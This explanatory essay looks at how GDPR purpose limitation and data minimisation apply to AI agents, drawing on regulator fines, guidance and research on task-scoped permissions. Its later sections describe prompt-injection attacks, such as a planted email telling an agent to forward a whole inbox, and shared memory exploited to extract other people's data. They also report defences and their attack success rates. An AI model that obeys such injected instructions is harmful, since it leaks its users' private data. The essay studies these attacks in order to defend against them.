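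In October 2018, less than five months after the GDPR took effect, the Portuguese data protection authority fined a hospital in Barreiro, near Lisbon, €400,000 for breaking data minimisation and the duties to keep data confidential and secure. The hospital employed 296 doctors that year, but its computer system had 985 active accounts with a doctor's level of access. Those accounts gave access to any patient's file, whatever the doctor's speciality, and some social workers could see clinical files too. The authority rejected the hospital's argument that the health ministry had supplied the system. The hospital said it would contest the fine in court.

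In 2018, Haga hospital in The Hague found that 85 employees had looked at a Dutch celebrity's medical file without good reason. The Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000 in June 2019 because it checked its access logs too rarely and did not require two-factor authentication. The fine was not for letting too many people open files. The authority also threatened further penalties of up to €300,000 if the hospital did not fix both problems. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021.

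Hospitals have a good reason to avoid narrow permissions, because a doctor on night duty may need the file of any patient who comes in. Checking the logs afterwards allows for this, but it relies on staff fearing getting caught, and it comes too late to protect a patient whose file they have already read improperly.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made the best-known attempt to punish a maker of generative AI. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, soon after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In a decision dated November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

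According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Garante charged OpenAI with failing to report the fault, training its models on personal data without a lawful basis, informing people badly, lacking age checks, and not carrying out an earlier order to run an information campaign. The Garante did not accuse OpenAI of breaking purpose limitation. It treated training a chatbot on data that people had published for other reasons as a question of lawful basis, though this looks like a natural case for purpose limitation.

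A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. In its full reasoning, published in May 2026, it held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante's decision, according to Mondaq.

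The annulment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. The Garante's three years of work ended with no fine, no campaign and no ruling on how the GDPR applies to training. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its lawful basis, its privacy information and its lack of age checks, although PPC Land calls the OpenAI penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch.

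### Ireland's supervision of AI companies

OpenAI's move put it under Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which was already the lead regulator for many of the largest technology firms. The DPC mostly deals with new AI products by talking to their makers before launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that the process is separate from the formal inquiries that can end in fines.

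That report, published in September 2026, covers about 180 AI products and services, including agents, that the supervisors examined from 2021 to 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says that most engagements ended in recommendations, and credits them with improvements in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. A deputy commissioner told a conference that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

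Transparency was the most prominent problem, arising in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The DPC insisted that explaining the processing afterwards does not replace telling people beforehand. Its report has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on purpose limitation.

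Supervision by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can change how companies train AI on personal data. In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI models on its European members' data. People had given LinkedIn that data to find jobs and keep in touch with colleagues, so this was a new use. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), LinkedIn agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, give members clearer notices, and filter out sensitive material such as posts about trade unions. Meta had paused a similar plan for Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 at the DPC's request. It resumed after improving its notices, objection form and data filters.

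In both cases the reuse went ahead in a narrower form. The DPC stressed that it had not approved either company's training or found it lawful, but it saw no need to intervene further against LinkedIn for the time being. The companies can therefore train their models and the DPC can still act later, but users have no decision on whether training is compatible with the purpose for which they shared their data.

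The DPC can be tougher when a company has already started using personal data to train AI. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using public posts to train its AI tool Grok, according to the law firm William Fry. It was the first time the DPC had used its power to seek such an order. X promised the court that it would stop processing the data, and later made the promise permanent. In 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data for AI training, but did not finish it that year.

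### No known penalty over an agent

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a company over an AI agent's use of personal data. The public record so far consists of conversations between authorities and companies.

OpenAI told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as comparing flight prices and booking a restaurant. The DPC read OpenAI's risk assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system's inner workings so it could see the safeguards itself. It then recommended better information for users. The changes the DPC lists are a revised help page, a link to that page, and notices telling people to watch the agent because it has significant authority to act for them. None of these changes limits what the agent can access. The product launched in the EU in July 2025.

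Late in 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) confronted several companies over a more serious plan to train models on private messages that their agents or other personal AI tools had read for users. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that the companies had committed not to do this. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and stated that it did not comply with the GDPR. It also pointed out that people who write to someone with an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. This applies to the plumber and the sister whose messages are in the household's mailbox.

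Like the sale of the household's bathroom plans, this would have been a reuse of messages that the agent had good reason to open. If the commitments hold, the DPC prevented that reuse within weeks, while the FTC took years to penalise Twitter for a reuse that had already affected 140 million people. But the statement does not name the companies or the GDPR articles that the plan would have broken, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies keep their word, and other firms have no legal ruling to apply to their own plans. The DPC promised further action if necessary.

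### Which breaches are easier to prove

Inspectors can detect excessive access before anyone uses it, and for as long as it lasts. In Barreiro, they could prove the breach by comparing a list of accounts with a list of doctors, without having to find anyone who had misused an account or show what anyone intended. Similarly, anyone who looked at the settings of Uber's shared key could see that it gave access to everything.

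Proving what people did with their access is harder. The Haga hospital could identify 85 employees who had opened a patient's file without being involved in the treatment, because its system recorded who had opened the file and it knew who was treating the patient. Tschantz and colleagues showed that a log like this can disprove a claim that the access was for treatment. Ring had no such records and never found out how many people had watched videos improperly.

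The phone-number cases could be proved because they had two unusual features. Facebook and Twitter had told users that the numbers were for protecting their accounts, so advertising was plainly a different purpose. Outsiders could also see the new use, because advertisers took part in it. If Facebook had used the numbers only to train an internal model, the Northeastern and Princeton researchers would have had nothing to test. In LinkedIn's case, the DPC knew about the training plan because the company had disclosed it to the regulator.

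The published record is therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of breach is. It will rarely include data reuse that a company keeps inside its own systems and never announces, but it is more likely to include a breach that an inspector can find by counting accounts.

Part of checking an agent's access limits should be easy, because an inspector can list the mailboxes, accounts and tools that the agent can reach. But the Portuguese inspectors could also compare the 985 doctor accounts with the hospital's 296 doctors, because being a doctor is a defined job. A general-purpose agent has no defined job, so an inspector has no similar figure to compare with its permissions.

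### How far penalties deter

Orders that forbade deception in general terms did not stop Facebook and Twitter from misusing phone numbers. Facebook began asking for the numbers three years after its 2012 order, and Twitter two years after its 2011 order. Uber had its second major breach in 2016, while the FTC was still investigating the first. Both times, the intruders got in with a key that engineers had left in shared code.

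There are some signs that penalties work. Twitter stopped using security data for advertising in September 2019, two months after Facebook's $5 billion settlement. The settlement may have prompted the change, but the timing is also consistent with Twitter finding the problem in a routine review. The Dutch authority fined a second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, €440,000 in early 2021 for the same two failings as Haga. OLVG's failings began before Haga's fine, so they are only weak evidence that the fine did not deter other hospitals.

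A proper test would compare similar companies that did and did not face a credible threat of a fine, and none of these cases allows that comparison. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €530.8 million in fines in 2025, of which €530 million was a single penalty against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. The size of that penalty suggests that purpose and access breaches are not the greatest risk for a company in Ireland.

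Specific orders give better grounds for confidence than general ones because they leave little room to argue about what they mean. Examples are the ban on Facebook using security phone numbers for advertising and the order for Haga to check its logs and introduce two-factor authentication. But an authority can write such an order only once it knows exactly what went wrong, so it can rarely write one in advance for a general-purpose agent.

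### Vague purposes

US law gives companies a reason to state their purposes broadly. If Twitter had asked for phone numbers "to secure your account and for other business purposes", the FTC would have had a harder case, even if users had read only the part about security.

Broad wording has not always protected companies, however. Ring claimed in its terms of service that it could use customers' recordings for product improvement and development, which could describe almost any use. The FTC still charged that Ring had unlawfully let staff review the videos for this purpose, because the company had buried the information in long documents and had not obtained customers' consent. In January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million, partly because the company had described its purposes too vaguely for users to understand what it did with their data. France's highest administrative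 court upheld the fine in 2020.

Companies with broad purposes have paid fines and lost cases, but usually under a related rule that was easier to apply. The CNIL relied on the duties to inform people and obtain valid consent, not on the rule that purposes must be specific. The Court of Justice limited Meta's advertising through data minimisation, and the Garante pursued OpenAI over the lawful basis for its training. A company can often satisfy a transparency rule by rewriting its notice, as Etsy did in 2025 when the DPC objected to how it explained a customer service chatbot. The new notice gave customers more detail about how long Etsy kept their chats, and the chatbot went live a month later.

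## Can a general-purpose agent have a purpose narrow enough to limit it?

Etsy's customer service chatbot had one job, so Etsy could describe its purpose in a sentence. The company behind the household assistant doesn't know whether the next request will be about a plumber, a holiday or a divorce. Some legal scholars conclude that purpose limitation cannot work for such systems, but data protection authorities in the UK, Spain and Ireland still apply it to them.

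### The dispute over big data

Scholars had a similar dispute about big data, the practice of gathering very large data sets and searching them for unexpected patterns. *Incompatible* (Zarsky, 2017) argued that the GDPR does not fit such analysis, because a company would have to tell people in advance about uses that it discovers only by analysing their data. *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (Moerel and Prins, 2016) proposed dropping purpose limitation as a separate test and asking instead whether a company has a legitimate interest in its use of the data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) reports that most of the literature found purpose limitation incompatible with the unexpected discoveries that big data promises.

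Agents are an easier case than big data analysis in one respect, because the user sets the task before the agent looks for data. A big data analyst has the data first and then looks for a use. When the household assistant opens the plumber's email, the user has already told it what the email is for.

### The argument that agents don't fit the law

The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues against applying purpose limitation to agents. It says the GDPR assumes that a person decides beforehand what data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it. An agent with an open-ended goal works out its own steps, so nobody can make those decisions for it in advance.

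The essay compares two kinds of program that gather data from websites. The older kind follows a fixed script and copies particular fields. An agent might instead receive the goal "map regional market sentiment" and choose which sites and forums to read as it goes. Whoever runs it cannot know beforehand whether it will collect personal data or link anonymous profiles to each other. An advance declaration of what data the agent will access therefore risks becoming "a legal fiction".

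Another example is an agent connected to a fitness tracker. It starts by counting steps and later infers that the wearer is burnt out or has a heart condition. This may be the kind of incompatible reuse that the GDPR is meant to prevent, but the essay argues that an agent "cannot pause mid-execution" to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

These examples support three different claims:

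- nobody can state the agent's purpose in advance;
- a purpose broad enough to cover everything the agent might do excludes nothing;
- the agent will change the purpose while it works.

Each could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Can anyone state the purpose in advance?

In the website example, nobody can predict the agent's steps, but its purpose may still be clear. Another of the essay's examples, "Find the top 10 trending items on Amazon", is a precise goal even if no one knows which pages the agent will open.

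In its February 2026 guidance for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) makes this point with the example of a business trip. An agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar. It contacts hotels and checks exchange rates, the state of the roads and railways, the weather and the news, then buys the tickets and sends the employee a plan. An office assistant used to do this with the same data and services, or the employer hired a travel agency. Employers could say that the purpose was to arrange a trip without predicting every phone call an assistant would make.

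The AEPD concludes that the analysis of purpose and data minimisation is the same in all three cases. It advises organisations to first imagine people doing the agent's work, and then consider what the technology changes. This helps clear the "technological fog" that the AEPD thinks the mere mention of agentic AI can create.

The comparison has limits, because an office assistant would not read twelve years of mail to find one bill, while an agent could do so in minutes. The AEPD warns that research agents that go through hundreds of online sources could compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a legal basis. The operator may also be unable to tell people beforehand what categories of data the agent will collect about them. These are serious data minimisation and transparency problems, but they arise even when the purpose is clear.

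Whether the household assistant has a specific purpose for reading messages depends on when it reads them. If it opens messages only after a request, it reads them for a particular task. If the company instead copies and indexes the whole mailbox as soon as the user connects it, to speed up later searches, it processes twelve years of messages before the user has asked for anything. Its only purpose at that point is that the messages might be useful later, and the ICO has told organisations that this is not a good enough reason to give an agent access. The critics are right about this design, but the company could have built the assistant to read messages only on request.

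### Does a broad purpose exclude anything?

The company might state its purpose as "to carry out the tasks that the user requests". The National Law Review essay attributes this solution to defenders of the GDPR, who believe a controller can comply by declaring a broad objective at the start. Sceptics reply that many platforms have already rewritten their privacy policies to allow AI training on users' data by default, often without giving them a meaningful way to refuse. The ICO also sees a risk that organisations will set purposes "too broadly in order to encompass all potential operations".

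Even this broad purpose excludes things the user did not ask for, such as the company selling the household's bathroom plans to a kitchen showroom or training a model on a sister's messages. The company could add advertising and training to its list of purposes, but it would have to state them openly and find a lawful basis for each. Purpose limitation can therefore restrict what the company does for its own benefit, even if nobody can predict what the user will ask for next.

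A purpose that covers every task restricts an agent much less than a narrow one does. It gives no reason to keep the agent out of any folder, and it also weakens data minimisation.

The ICO wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of an agent's life, because development and use involve different personal data and different reasons for processing it. Separating the stages helps an organisation see the scope of each activity, check that it complies with the law, and keep evidence that it does.

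This works well for an agent with a definite job. A shop might use old complaints to test a complaints agent, and new complaints to answer the customers who sent them. Both purposes are narrow. The maker of a personal assistant can define the purpose of testing just as precisely, but the purpose of the assistant in use still covers everything people might ask of it. To narrow that, the maker would need a separate purpose for each request and some way to keep the agent to it.

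The ICO found that organisations disagree about how to limit what agents can access. Many of those it consulted wanted the user or the deploying organisation to choose beforehand which information and systems an agent could use for a specific purpose. Some suggested widening this access gradually as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents more information from the start, because context helps them learn and personalise their results. The ICO accepts that data minimisation may be hard to achieve with flexible, open-ended agents, and considers it unclear which technical measures will let them achieve their goals while processing data appropriately.

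### Does the agent change the purpose while it works?

An agent can be built to pause, because the software around the model can hold any tool call until a rule or a person approves it. The ICO gives the example of an agent that must request permission before it accesses certain personal information.

A controller can do much of the weighing under Article 6(4) before launch, for types of use rather than single steps, although no lawyer could weigh the factors at every step. It could decide, for example, that an agent may use step counts to suggest walking routes but not to assess anyone's health. The National Law Review essay argues that neither the developer nor the user could have predicted the inference about the wearer's heart, but a developer who reads the essay could now predict it.

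A rule on tool calls would still miss many inferences. A model that already has the user's step counts and calendar can infer that the user is burnt out without requesting anything else, so the software has no request to hold. That inference might then affect how the assistant words an email to the user's employer. This is the best evidence for the critics, because the data is put to a new use that nobody chose and no access check would catch.

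The ICO warns that agents may look for new personal information about people without their knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose. They may also infer special category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as a person's health or religion, even if their purpose does not require it. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether an agent might do this. If it might, the organisation must meet the stricter legal conditions for special category data and tell people that the agent may infer it, or it could restrict the agent's ability to do so.

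It is less clear that such an inference changes the purpose in the legal sense, because the purposes that matter in law are the controller's. Suppose the assistant infers burnout while planning a user's holiday, and the company neither wanted the inference nor uses it. The company may have processed more data than necessary, but it has hardly adopted a new purpose. If it stores the inference and uses it to advertise sleeping pills, the purpose has changed, and someone at the company probably made that decision.

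The AEPD draws a less clear line. It warns that agents can "add additional purposes" to an existing activity, and tells organisations to review their compliance when they introduce a new purpose. It also reminds controllers that they must inform people about a new purpose before reusing data for it. A controller can't do that if it only discovers the reuse afterwards in a log.

Law professor Ana Beduschi takes a more moderate position than the mismatch essay. In the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she says agentic AI "does not render the GDPR obsolete". She sees the GDPR as an appropriate baseline that needs support from audits, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. As agents become more autonomous, she would rely less on people intervening in individual steps and more on oversight of the whole system, including the ability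 to adjust or stop the agent.

Beduschi also points out that personal data used in one task may influence how an agent makes later decisions. If the person then asks the company to erase the data, deleting the original message might not remove that influence. Her study supports the critics' view that agents strain the law, but not their conclusion that its principles have become obsolete.

### One agent, several purposes

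The AEPD says that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself". An agent is a means of carrying out a processing activity, such as arranging staff travel or handling complaints, and that activity already has a purpose. If an organisation uses one agent for both, each activity keeps its own purpose and limits on data, so the organisation doesn't need a single purpose that covers everything the agent does.

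Organisations already have to keep a record of their processing activities. The AEPD tells them to update it when an agent takes over an activity, for example if the agent uses new categories of data or sends data to new recipients. They should also define which services and data sources the agent can access for each activity.

The limits can be narrower still, because an activity consists of several operations. An agent that answers email automatically needs the text of a reply to check its grammar, but not the recipient's name. To send the reply, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list and read everyone's names, or ask the organiser about that one employee. Both methods serve the same purpose, so the organisation has to choose the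 less intrusive one when it designs the process.

The AEPD applies the same approach to memory, the information an agent stores for later use. It distinguishes between memory that serves the whole organisation and memory that belongs to one activity, case or user. An organisation could put all of this in one store and let the agent pick out what it needs, or it could keep the parts separate, so that a password a user supplied for one purpose is not available to a different task that needs one.

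Suppose a customer service agent remembers past complaints so it can handle new ones better. It may need to remember the faults and solutions, but not the customers' names. If the names remain in a shared memory, a customer could use prompt injection to extract other people's details. The AEPD suggests deleting unnecessary information, setting time limits, and turning memory off for risky parts of a task.

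This answer works well for an employer that can list its activities, but it fails if staff bypass the list. The AEPD considers that a real temptation because some tools let people without technical training connect an agent to company systems very quickly. An agent built this way may never appear in the employer's records, in which case nobody has assigned it a purpose or separated its memory.

Households don't keep a list of processing activities, and the AEPD's guidance expressly excludes domestic use. Separating memory would also remove much of what makes a personal assistant useful. An assistant that remembers the plumber's account number can pay the next bill faster, and one that remembers the user's knee injury from a doctor's letter can avoid booking a skiing holiday.

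The user could instead allow separate memories for home, health and work. Someone would then have to decide where each piece of information belongs, and a single email from a sister might cover her illness, a loan and plans for Christmas. Few users would sort their mail by hand, so the assistant would probably do it, and its limits would then depend on its own judgement.

### Extending the rule to trained models

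Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier agree with the critics that purpose limitation works badly, but want to extend it. They call the GDPR's version "toothless" for several reasons. Controllers judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, using loose criteria. They can skip this test if people consent. And when many organisations exchange large amounts of data, people can no longer trace who uses their data or why.

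The GDPR also stops applying once data is truly anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine researchers at a university hospital who train a model on voice recordings from psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve diagnosis. The model can detect signs of depression in anyone's voice but contains no personal data about the patients, so the hospital can sell it to an insurer. The insurer then uses it to screen people who call to apply for a policy. The GDPR covers this screening, but applicants may feel they have to consent to get insurance.

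The proposal would allow an organisation to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. In the example, the hospital could share the model for medical care but not for insurance. If it shared the anonymised recordings instead, a company would have to find out why the hospital had collected them before training its own model on them.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also propose oversight by a supervisory authority. Before training a model, an organisation would have to assess how others might misuse it, including for purposes the organisation does not intend. If it found a high-risk use, it would have to enter the model in a public register. It would need the authority's permission to release such a model for anyone to download. The authority could instead require the organisation to keep the model on its own servers and give access only to users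 whose purposes matched the registered one.

The proposal suits the hospital's model, which has one purpose and one source of data. But a language model learns from text that vast numbers of people wrote for different reasons, such as selling a car or reviewing a restaurant. Few of them wrote to help an assistant do tasks like paying bills, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid most of what a personal assistant does. A looser reading would let the developer register "general assistance" as the purpose, which would bring back the problem of broad purposes.

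The rule also would not limit what an agent reads while it works. A developer could train a model entirely on data that people had provided for training, and a user could still connect it to twelve years of mail. The proposal would help prevent a company from training a model on messages that an agent has read. The sister did not write about Christmas to improve a language model, so under this rule the company could not train on her message, even if it removed her name first.

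### Who is the controller?

All these approaches need someone to choose the purpose and take responsibility for it. The GDPR gives this role to the controller, while a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The agent is neither a controller nor a processor. Beduschi argues that agents remain tools of the people or organisations that deploy them. The ICO warns that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors, but they remain responsible for how they use personal information.

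The AEPD is fairly clear that an organisation that uses an agent is the controller, whether it runs the agent on its own computers or buys it as a service. The role of each outside company depends on what the agent does with it.

| What the agent does | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| Looks up opening hours without revealing who is asking | None under data protection law |
| Sends personal data to a translation service as part of its work | Processor |
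| Sends a patient's medical expenses from a clinic to an insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs as a service that another company provides | The provider is a processor |

A provider that uses a customer's data to retrain its own language model is pursuing a purpose unrelated to the customer's. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may sometimes be lawful, but expects the organisation that hired the provider to check the terms and look for alternatives if necessary. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that unlawfully decides on purposes of its own counts as a controller for that processing.

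The agent can also bring in new controllers during a task. A website might ask it to accept cookies or agree to a contract before showing a price. If the agent accepts, the user may unknowingly enter into a relationship with a company. The AEPD therefore advises organisations not to let agents consent automatically without some form of control.

With a personal assistant, the roles are much harder to assign. The user chooses the purpose by deciding to pay the plumber, but the household exemption may put the user outside the GDPR. The company that provides the assistant is subject to the GDPR but did not choose the task.

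One interpretation is that the company acts as the user's processor. It would have to keep the data secure and follow the user's instructions. But Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for purpose limitation, and the controller here would be the user, who would be exempt. Nobody would then have a legal duty to limit the purpose of the payment.

The company may instead be a controller, because it decides which tools the assistant has, what the assistant remembers and how long to keep the logs. It would then have to specify a purpose. It can't mention the plumber, because it writes its privacy notice long before the user has a leak. It will probably describe the purpose as carrying out the user's requests. This would make the company legally responsible, but it wouldn't narrow the purpose.

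The user might run a small business from the same mailbox. When the assistant sends an invoice to a client, the household exemption no longer applies, and the user may become a controller, with all the duties that involves. The user is unlikely to notice the change, and the assistant is unlikely to detect it.

If the company uses the data for its own benefit, for example by training models on users' messages or selling what it learns from them, it has chosen that purpose itself and is a controller under either interpretation. The ICO also says that members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply rules for governing an agent without help, which is a practical reason to put responsibility on suppliers.

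### Ireland's statement on agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) addressed companies' own use of data in December 2026, when it secured commitments from several companies not to train models on private messages. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes agents' access to private communications as "on an unprecedented scale".

In the statement, the DPC also sees significant risks in connecting an agent to apps or services that hold special category data, such as health data. Several companies have promised not to train models on this data, and the DPC is still discussing this and other matters with them. It is less strict here than on private messages. It rejected training on private messages as contrary to the GDPR, but said that companies may not train on special category data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". A company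 could therefore argue that it complies.

The ban on training with private messages shows how a limit can work without a narrow purpose. It applies equally to an agent that pays plumbers and one that plans weddings, because training a model on the messages is a separate use that the companies choose themselves. They do not need to predict what users will ask their agents to do.

But the statement deals only with training. The DPC sets no limit on how much of a mailbox an agent may read to carry out a task, and it doesn't explain how specific the purpose of a personal assistant must be, or whether the user or the company is the controller for each task. The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but this does little for the plumber and the sister, who never signed up for the agent.

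More decisions may follow. According to Woollacott, the DPC plans to examine other data protection problems with agents together with its European counterparts, and had already told companies in September that it expected more cases involving agents.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change the law before those decisions arrive. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's rules on data and technology. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a proposed Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would fall outside the GDPR for any company with no reasonable means of identifying the person it was about.

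In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition and saw no need for a special provision on AI training, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides. If lawmakers kept the provision, the authorities wanted more transparency and a clearer right to object.

By June, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was working on a compromise without several of these reforms. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the remaining parts had mostly moved into recitals and guidance from the data protection authorities. Recitals explain a law but do not bind like its articles.

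The position the member states agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition of personal data but would make AI training easier. As Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could train on personal data if they had a legitimate interest, even without replacing people's names with codes. The legal basis would remain Article 6, and people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

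The European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. Its members must first work through many proposed amendments to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy, more than 1,000 of which the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026).

Like the proposal Moerel and Prins made ten years earlier, the Council's plan relies on legitimate interests to permit new uses of data. But it would keep the purpose test, so a company with a legitimate interest in training would still have to show that training is compatible with the reason it obtained the data. That would be difficult to show for messages that an agent opened to pay a bill.

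The EU Council presidency's proposal to treat scientific research as automatically compatible could offer a way around the compatibility test. The Council's working paper defines research by principles that include independence, a contribution to the public interest, and results that others can verify. A company that studies users' messages to improve its assistant might claim to meet some of these principles, but would struggle to show independence. An earlier Council draft treated research as compatible only if it complied "with the principle of purpose limitation", which is what compatibility is supposed to establish.

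## How can an agent's permissions be cut down to one task?

Task-scoped permissions last for only one request, so an assistant's access can be much narrower than its stated purpose, even if that purpose covers whatever the user requests. An agent that does many kinds of tasks then uses many permissions over time but holds only a few at any moment.

Suppose an assistant can do 50 kinds of task, and each needs four permissions: two that every task uses, such as searching the mail, and two that no other task uses. With standing permissions, the assistant always holds every permission that any task needs, which is 2 + 50 × 2 = 102. With task-scoped permissions, it holds only the four its current task needs. If a stranger takes control of the assistant through an email while it is paying the plumber, the stranger can misuse 102 permissions if they are standing, but only four if they are task-scoped.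 If the maker adds a 51st kind of task, the standing set grows to 104 and the task-scoped set stays at four.

On this argument, generality defeats least privilege only if the agent keeps its access between tasks. The count slightly overstates the benefit of task-scoped access, since one of the four permissions may be the power to make payments, which can do more harm than most of the other 98 together. But a single fixed policy for every task also does badly in practice. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email on a Linux computer. The agent completed none under a fixed policy that prohibited all changes, because every task required writing something. It completed 12.2 on average under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy did not stop it from following instructions in a planted message to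 forward confidential emails.

### What the agent finds on the way

Limiting an agent's access to what a task needs requires knowing what those needs are, and often nobody does at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The email turns out to be a to-do list. It tells the agent to write a summary of the latest emails and send it to the user on Slack, a chat service. The agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

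The to-do list and the hostile email both reach the agent as results of a tool call, and acting on either requires more access. The agent can't finish the task if the system refuses all extra access, but the attacker gets access to the inbox if the system grants every request.

The plumber's invoice is a milder case of this problem when the bill is behind a link to a customer portal. If one tradesperson in ten sends such a link (an invented figure), an assistant without a browser gets stuck on one invoice in ten, while an assistant with a browser can reach any website even when handling the other nine, which only require opening an attachment. The assistant could ask for a browser when it finds a link, but that would interrupt the user.

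### Levels of narrowing

Software can narrow an agent's access at several points between the user's request and the result:

- **Visible tools.** The software around the model can leave the payment tool off the list that the model sees.
- **Calls.** It can show the tool but check each call before carrying it out.
- **Arguments.** These are the values the model fills in, such as the payee and the amount. A rule can allow £180 to the plumber and refuse £1,800, or any other account.
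- **Returned data.** The software can remove unrelated messages from the search results before the model reads them.
- **Sub-agents.** An agent that hands part of a job to another agent can pass on only the access that part requires.

Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the user through the company that deploys the agent to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink along this chain.

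Most online services control access more coarsely than this. They use OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without knowing the password. The user approves one or more "scopes", each covering a group of operations. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a user who wants to send Bob $100 must grant permission to make transfers, and the bank never learns the intended payee or amount. A finer scope such as "transfer up to $500" would help only a little. There are too many combinations of payee and amount to give each its own scope, and some amounts aren't known until the agent looks something up, as when the user asks it to pay a quarter of a bank balance.

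A permission may also allow more than its name suggests, because tools can have undisclosed effects. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that is documented only as writing a file. Its code also reports the size of the file's contents to a metrics service, so a user who permits the write unknowingly permits the report. They propose analysing each tool's code for such effects and wrapping the risky parts in small sandboxes that receive new limits with every call. So far they have tried this on one real tool server.

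### Hiding tools until the task needs them

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide risky tools from the model until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorised them. Each tool has a description of what must be true before it can run, what becomes true afterwards, and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, reversible changes are medium risk, and sending, deleting and paying are high risk. For riskier tools, the description also lists facts that a trusted step must establish first. For example, the tool for transferring money requires a confirmed payment, which a separate confirmation step can record but the text of an email can't.

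At each step, the software looks for the route from the current situation to the goal with the lowest score. The score is the number of tools on the route plus λ times their total risk, where λ sets how strongly to avoid risk. Low-risk tools count 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. At the default of λ = 2, the risk of one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software chooses a risk-free route instead if it is fewer than eight steps longer. The software then shows the model only the next tool on the route. If that tool lacks authorisation, the software shows a step that could supply it, and if there is no such step, it requests outside help.

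Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. For the main test, they replaced the language model with a simple program that carried out every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
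|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those the task needed next | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Those needed next and authorised | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

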